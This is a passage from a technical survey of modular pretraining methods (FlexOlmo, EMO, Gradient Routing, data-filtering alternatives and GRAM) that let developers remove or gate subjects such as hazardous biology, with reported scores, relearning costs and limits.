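Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, closed this gap for organisations that want to contribute private data without sharing it. Their procedure has three steps:

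1. The developer trains an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on public text.
2. Each data owner builds a mixture with two copies of the public model's feedforward parts, which serve as experts. One copy and all the shared layers stay frozen. The owner trains only the other copy and its part of the gate.
3. The developer collects the owners' experts and their parts of the gate into one model, with no joint training.

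The private expert still learns in a blend with the public one, so it depends on the public expert, but the public expert is frozen and doesn't depend on it. Suppose the public expert outputs 6, the target is 10 and the weights are equal. The private expert then learns to output 14. Removing it returns the answer to 6, which is what the public model would have given. Removing the public expert would leave 14, but there is no need to remove it. A version of the model whose experts trained without the frozen public expert averaged 38.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 46.7 for a version that used it.

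The final model combines the public expert with seven others and has 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 on mathematics and from 1.1 to 17.2 on code. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

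Because the shared layers never learn from private data, deleting an owner's expert and its part of the gate removes the influence of that data. An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly, because it tunes the whole gate on public texts that a classifier picked for their resemblance to the private data. Without that step, the average score was still 51.3.

Keeping the data separate did not reduce accuracy much. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A conventional mixture trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

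### Groups that emerge in training

Assigning experts to data requires someone to choose the categories in advance. In conventional models the categories emerge during training, but the resulting groups of experts are hard to separate. For instance, removing the Arabic experts from Command A+ also raised the loss on English. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to avoid both problems by pushing experts to form groups that can work alone, without naming the categories.

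Tokens in the same document usually share a subject, and EMO uses this during training. The gate averages its weights over the whole document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as a pool. It then picks each token's experts only from that pool. The pool size varies at random between documents so that training produces working groups of many sizes. To keep training stable, load balancing has to count tokens over many documents at once.

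The model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and 128 experts per layer. After training it on a trillion tokens, Wang and colleagues kept only the experts most relevant to each subject of the MMLU test. They also tried a cheaper version, which trained conventionally and used document pools only for a final 50 billion tokens. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Experts kept per layer | Pools throughout training | Pools only at the end |
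|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

A model that never used pools lost about 10 percentage points with 32 experts and 15 with 16. Guessing would score 25%, so those losses removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. Training the experts for separate use slightly lowered most scores when all experts were available. EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the conventional model on four of five groups of tests and slightly above it on MMLU.

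These tests show that a group of experts is sufficient for its subject, but removing the group will remove the subject from the model only if the group is also necessary. If a developer removes the 32 experts that are best at biology, the other 96 might still contain a good deal of biological knowledge. Wang and colleagues propose switching off groups linked to gambling or risky biomedical knowledge, but only as future work.

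In a first attempt to improve one group separately, they took 32 experts out, trained them further and put them back. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the 32 experts alone, so the other experts apparently still interfered.

### Routing gradients instead of inputs

In a mixture with top-k gating, the gate determines both which experts run on an input and which learn from it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. Its method runs the whole network as usual but blocks some of the derivatives during backpropagation. The developer uses labels on the data to choose which derivatives to block.

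For the activity a of some part of the network, the method computes

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no derivative backward. Whatever the mask m is, x equals a, so the network's output does not change. The derivative, however, is m times its normal value. With m at 1 the parameters that produced a learn normally, and with m at 0 they learn nothing through this path.

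Suppose a network adds the output of a core to that of a small module. On a virology text, the core outputs 6, the module outputs 0 and the target is 10. If gradient routing masks the core's gradients, training raises the module's output to 4 and leaves the core's at 6. The module learns only what the core lacks, so removing the module returns the network's output to 6. If a gate ran only the module, training would instead raise the module's output to 10.

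Cloud and colleagues applied this to a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those units. To see whether the knowledge came back, they trained the model briefly on general text and then on two texts from a collection about hazardous biology. The losses on other texts, in nats per token, were:

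| Text | Before removal | Just after removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the units at first hurt general text even more than biology. The forward pass had used them on every text, so the rest of the network depended on them and the condition for removal did not hold. Retraining repaired most of the damage, leaving perplexity about 20% higher on hazardous biology and 3% higher on general text, a selective but modest effect. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation barely changed the result for biology, so the units had stored information about more than those words.

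Gradient routing can also work inside a mixture with a gate. In a small grid world, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent with two experts to walk to either of two kinds of square. When an episode was labelled with the kind of square the agent reached, they updated only the matching expert. At run time they shifted the gate's weight to the expert for the desired square, and the agent went there even where no label was available. With labels on 5% of episodes, this method did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. It works only if one expert can produce coherent behaviour alone, as it could in this simple task.

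### Training the core to work alone

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with the damage that removal causes by changing the forward pass as well. Their method uses three rules:

- On text labelled for removal, the whole network runs, but only the reserved parameters learn.
- On text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the core has to answer without them.
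- On unlabelled text, everything runs and everything learns.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Deleting the reserved parameters raised the loss on biology above that of a model trained without biology articles. The loss on general subjects was slightly higher than an ordinary model's, by about as much as if the ordinary model had been trained with 5% less computation.

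Shilov and colleagues then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text. It needed 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the biology in the original data, to return to the ordinary model's loss. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, recovered within 13 million. After deletion, the model could therefore still relearn biology, but about as slowly as if it had never been trained on the articles.

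Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several abilities and to different groups of users. Their design, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a dense model, one for each restricted subject:

h = core(x) + Σ mᵢ moduleᵢ(x),

where the provider sets each mᵢ to 1 or 0. GRAM has no learned gate. In training, the label on a text selects the module, which always learns from that text, while the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text the core usually runs alone but sometimes runs with a random module, so that it works either way.

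The main model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues report that one such model performed nearly as well as five separate models, each trained on a different selection of the data, with a fifth of the training computation. When they tried to restore a removed subject with about half a million tokens of text, it was about as hard to restore in GRAM as in the models that had never trained on it. Switching on all four modules at once did not weaken performance on virology, although training had never combined them. Raising a module's weight from 0 to 1 gradually restored the ability while general performance stayed the same.

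Small adapters added to a frozen core after its training matched GRAM on most of these measures. They did worse when several were active together and when many texts lacked labels.

### Missing labels

All of these methods except EMO depend on someone labelling the data, and in a collection of billions of documents many labels will be missing or wrong. If a developer leaves the labelled texts out of training, the model still learns from every text that should have been labelled but wasn't. DEMix has the same problem, because unlabelled texts train the expert the developer intends to keep.

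Gradient routing suffers less from missing labels, which Cloud and colleagues explain by absorption. The reserved parameters first learn features from labelled texts. These features also help predict similar unlabelled texts, which leaves less error for the core to learn from. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the core learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from one million.

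Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with half the labels missing. They measured how well an ability had been removed by the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A lower ratio means better removal. The ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for a model trained without the labelled texts.

Absorption can also take in more than the developer intended. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in the running representation. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Florida. If absorption takes in related knowledge that the model should keep, it becomes a drawback.

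### Rebuilding from general knowledge

Even perfect labels don't bring a removed ability down to zero. In a small test on children's stories, a model trained without one topic still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on it, and GRAM had 0.61 with the topic's module removed. Most of what the models needed to predict those stories was ordinary English. Similarly, the public model behind FlexOlmo scored 76.0 for writing news and the complete model scored 80.7, so opting out of the news data could lower the score by only a few points.

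The gap may widen in larger models. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that performance on removed subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's as size increased, while performance on retained subjects stayed close to it. They suspect that larger models gain more from facts specific to a subject, which general text can't supply. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they measured loss, not whether a model could complete a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues also expect that users could get around their method by supplying the missing facts in the prompt.

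### Harm to neighbouring abilities

A restricted subject is harder to remove cleanly the more it shares with permitted ones. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two ways of leaving out data. Dropping only biology articles left biology in articles about medicine and chemistry. Dropping those subjects as well removed more biology but made the model worse at medicine and chemistry. Their method gave a better trade-off, because its loss on biology was higher than with either alternative and its loss on the related subjects was between the two.

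No choice of parameters can fully separate two abilities that use the same knowledge. Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine also helps in making a biological weapon, and a module that held all of it would be on or off for both. Roland and colleagues also leave open whether later training such a model to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation.
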